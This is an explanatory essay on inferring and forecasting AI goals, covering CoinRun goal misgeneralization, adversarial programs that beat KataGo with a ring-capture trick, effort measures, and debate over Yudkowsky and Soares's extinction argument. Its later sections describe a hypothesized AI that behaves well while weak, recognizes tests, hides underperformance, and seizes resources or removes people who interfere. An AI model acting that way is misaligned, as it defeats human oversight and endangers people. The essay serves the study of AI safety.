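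Shah raised this because some people argue that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction by pursuing the wrong goals. Nobody has observed a system in circumstances like that, so successful predictions elsewhere don't support the argument. He thought it needed other support, such as details of how the systems work, measured trends, or an analysis of what their training tends to produce. The post's author replied that an observer can require a goal to yield good predictions in new situations as well as old ones, but agreed that finding such a goal takes extra assumptions about what happens inside the system. They disagreed mostly about which systems to call agents, and a forecaster needs the extra assumptions whichever definition is used.

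### Four reasons to extrapolate

Suppose a passenger has reached the airport a hundred times with the same driver and is thinking of hiring him in another city, where he would give him a good map. He doesn't know whether the driver finds his own way or follows a printed list of turns, and he started out thinking that the two were equally likely. The roads were open on all hundred trips, so either kind of driver would have arrived, and the odds are still even. If a driver who finds his own way has a 97% chance of managing in the new city and one who needs a list has none, the forecast is

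0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485

Then the police close a bridge on the next trip, and the driver gets through. Say that a driver who finds his own way would do this 95% of the time, and one with a list 5% of the time, perhaps by following other cars. The passenger is now 95% sure that the driver finds his own way, and the forecast for the new city rises to

0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92

One trip with a closed bridge has nearly doubled a forecast that a hundred ordinary trips left unchanged.

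A track record therefore supports predictions about similar situations. Success in varied conditions supports predictions about new ones, but only if the conditions varied in the way that matters for the prediction. The driver's trip when the bridge was closed shows that he can change his route, but if every trip went to the airport, we can't conclude that he would take somebody to the harbour.

Someone who knows a system's design can find a limit before the system reaches it. The engineer could work out that the thermostat's heating would maintain the set temperature only down to −10°C outside, without observing a colder night. Knowledge of the design is the best of the four grounds when it is available. But engineers usually know much more about how they trained a neural network than about what the training produced.

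If something was shaped by selection, we have reason to expect it to be competent in the conditions where it was selected, but we can infer its goals less reliably. For most of human history, people who ate rich food when they could find it were also more likely to leave descendants, so their eating habits didn't show which of the two was their goal.

### The wasp and the cricket

Cognitive scientists have often used a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* to show how a purposeful-looking routine can break down. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short distance while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she will do this for as long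 as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Someone predicting her behaviour from the goal of getting the cricket into the burrow would expect her to skip the second inspection.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer checked this story in *The Sphex Story* (2013). The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the repetition in 1879, and Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous. Keijzer found that the evidence had been mixed from the beginning. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the routine about forty times, but wasps he tested from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later studies also did not find that wasps typically repeat the routine endlessly.

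The wasp is still a fair example of how a routine can fail when someone interferes in a way her ancestors never met. But a forecaster who trusted the popular story would be wrong about many wasps, because a famous failure, like any other behaviour, may not carry over to the next case.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Like selection, training a neural network keeps whatever earned reward in the training conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects an agent's goal in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels until it reached the coin competently, then put the coin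 in random places.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. An observer who had watched the training would have said that the agent's goal was the coin, and would have predicted its results on those levels very well. But "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all led to the same behaviour on every training level. Even a hundred thousand levels gave the observer no evidence about which goal was correct, because the obstacles varied but the coin's position relative to the wall did not.

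The researchers then looked for the goal inside the agent. One part of the agent chose its moves, and another, called the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall, it carried straight on all 114 times it got there. "Go right" was a better guide to its actions than "reach the wall", and someone relying on the critic would have predicted that it would stop.

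In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the researchers meant the agent to look for lines or for yellow things, and nothing in the training had distinguished the two.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. They tested the idea by applying Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to paths they constructed across a 20-by-20 grid. As before, a lower score means a better prediction.

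| Path | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |

The comparison easily identifies the path that no longer shows skill, but it gives the other two the same probability. A forecaster who learns only that something is an agent therefore still doesn't know whether it will go to the right place.

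#### What later work found

In CoinRun, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Training needed more variety in a similar experiment with cheese in the corner of a maze, where the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

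It is less clear how much the coin influenced the original agent. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with their own scoring and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

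Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy for agents that have already finished training. Their program explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and proposed two goals that fitted everything it had learned before, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person then chose between two pictures, which gave the program one bit of information. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both goals without asking anyone collected it in 65.42%. The developers tested their own proprietary method in a single game, so this is modest evidence that it would work elsewhere. It does show that very little extra information can be enough once somebody knows which two goals to compare.

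In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong. Further tests suggest that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent couldn't recognize that the coin was in an unfamiliar place, and a forecaster can't count on a system to notice that it has left the conditions it learned in.

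### A weak player that beats a champion program

A forecaster can also identify a system's goal correctly but misjudge its competence. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players when it examines about 4,000 positions before each move.

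Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy's network would respond to any position. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but it lost to human amateurs.

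The Elo formula shows how odd this is. A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620

points. That would put the adversary 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the adversary higher still. Elo ratings treat a player's strength as a single number, which works only if someone who beats a strong player can also be expected to beat a weak one.

KataGo was still playing to win. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. So the forecast failed because KataGo misjudged one kind of position. More calculation reduced this weakness but didn't eliminate it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million, which takes over an hour a move even on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert,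 learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo had been available since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of its many users, including professionals, had found this weakness. Their games were a good sample of what happens when somebody tries to play Go well, but the adversary was looking for exceptions. A passenger who picks 300 trips at random and arrives every time can be fairly sure that the driver will manage 99% of trips. But if an enemy who knows the other 1% chooses the trips, the driver can fail every time.

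#### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions, even though that version examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

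In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two ways to make Go programs more robust. First, they trained an adversary to find a new attack on KataGo, then trained KataGo against that attack, and repeated this for nine rounds. Second, they built a strong Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained a new adversary against each program. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

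| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before it trained against the trick | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with the new type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

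The adversaries differ, and some had much more training than others, so we can't tell from the figures whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat. We can tell that every defence left a weakness. Most of the attacks were new versions of the ring. People see little difference between these versions and can defend against them all in much the same way, but what KataGo learned from one didn't carry over reliably to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo, though KataGo was searching only 512 positions per move.

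Placing the coin at random in a few training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent. KataGo played 18% of its games against an adversary during the nine rounds of training, and that wasn't enough. The CoinRun researchers knew which single feature of the levels had to change, but a Go adversary can build a ring of stones in many ways. These experiments ended in 2024. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

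### Not trying, or not able

A missed coin and a lost game of Go both appear as failures in a record of results. To predict what happens next, an observer has to know whether the system was pursuing a different goal or lacked skill. The CoinRun agent avoided the monsters and reached the end of the level, so it could have reached most of the coins on the way. More skill at jumping would only have taken it to the end of the level more often. KataGo would have won more games if it had been better at judging rings of stones.

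Everitt and colleagues' measure, which compares an agent's results with what its abilities allow, can turn this into a forecast. Take two models whose towers both average 16 cm, where picking blocks at random gives 15 cm. The first could have averaged 17 cm and scores 0.5. The second measures so badly that 16 cm is the best it can do, and it scores 1. Now give both of them a better measuring tool, with which either could reach 18 cm. If their scores stay the same, the predictions are

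15 + 0.5 × (18 − 15) = 16.5 cm

for the first model and 18 cm for the second, although their past results were identical.

That calculation assumes that the score carries over from one situation to the next. Everitt and colleagues found some support for this when they tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task. It also differed from the model's overall performance, so it doesn't just measure ability. Prompts that urged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect.

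CoinRun allows a rough version of the same sum. Take the program that only goes right as the equivalent of chance, and take the best agent of Armstrong and colleagues as a guide to what was possible. The original agent's score for the coin is then

(59.13 − 55.50) / (71.70 − 55.50) ≈ 0.22

The true figure could well be lower, since the better agent had extra training and still missed more than a quarter of the coins. An observer can infer from a low score like this that the agent isn't making full use of its skills to get coins, but he still has to find out what it uses them for.

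The method depends on the model doing its best in the separate test of its ability. If it did worse than it could, the researchers would underestimate what it could have achieved in the main task and overestimate its effort there. The tests also cover only goals that the researchers give the model in its instructions.

### Forecasting agents that nobody has seen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the inference most boldly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task, humanity will go extinct. They don't claim to know how this would happen, and they offer the book's story about one possible course of events only as an illustration. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program.

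The chess player has seen such programs win thousands of games, and he knows that they play to win because somebody built them to. No one has that kind of evidence about a superintelligence, so the forecast has to rest on premises that each need their own support:

- The AI will steer towards some outcomes consistently, including in situations unlike its training.
- Those outcomes won't be the ones its developers intended.
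- It could achieve them better by taking control of resources that people need to live, or by removing people who might interfere.
- It will be able to do so against human opposition.
- No one will discover the problem and correct it in time.

If a forecaster gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 99% each, it is about 95%. Yudkowsky has long objected to such estimates. He thinks people who split a forecast into steps tend to give the later steps too low a probability, because they don't really imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Even so, a confident forecast of extinction needs strong support for every step.

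Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their support for the second premise on how training works. Developers reward behaviour without choosing the goal that produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped people's taste for sugar before artificial sweeteners existed. Their argument is an answer to Shah because it is about what training tends to produce. The CoinRun result supports part of it, since the agent did exactly what its reward called for throughout training but still ran past the coin afterwards.

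In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that evolution is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Unlike evolution, developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and can change its training in response or examine its internal workings. The CoinRun results also support him, since a few randomly placed coins were enough to produce a large improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can't safely create the situation that matters most, in which an AI could take control. An AI may behave well because it is too weak to succeed, and testing one that is strong enough might let it take control. Developers can simulate that situation, but this works only if the AI doesn't recognize it as a test.

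In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on AI improving very suddenly, and that the book doesn't show that it will. If progress is gradual, people can study each system and apply what they learn to a slightly more capable one. MacAskill made a similar point. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat everyone who might stop it, and all the earlier evidence will have come from systems that couldn't. How much this matters depends on how much a system's behaviour changes once it can succeed, and the two sides disagree about that.

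MacAskill also complained that the book moves too quickly from unintended goals to catastrophic ones. An AI whose goals were slightly wrong might still care about people, or prefer a safe bargain with them to a risky takeover attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. They argue that more energy and materials would help at least a little with most goals, and that very few goals are best achieved by keeping people alive and well. Their argument is about all the goals an AI could have, whereas MacAskill's objection is about the goals that developers trying to make it safe would actually produce.

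The Go results bear on the fourth premise. A much weaker player beat the superhuman program KataGo, so an AI being far more capable than us doesn't strictly imply that we would lose to it. But the weaker player had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against, the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor to look for a weakness, and no limit on how many games it could lose while learning. People facing a superintelligence might have none of these advantages, and the AI could search their defences for weaknesses in the same way.
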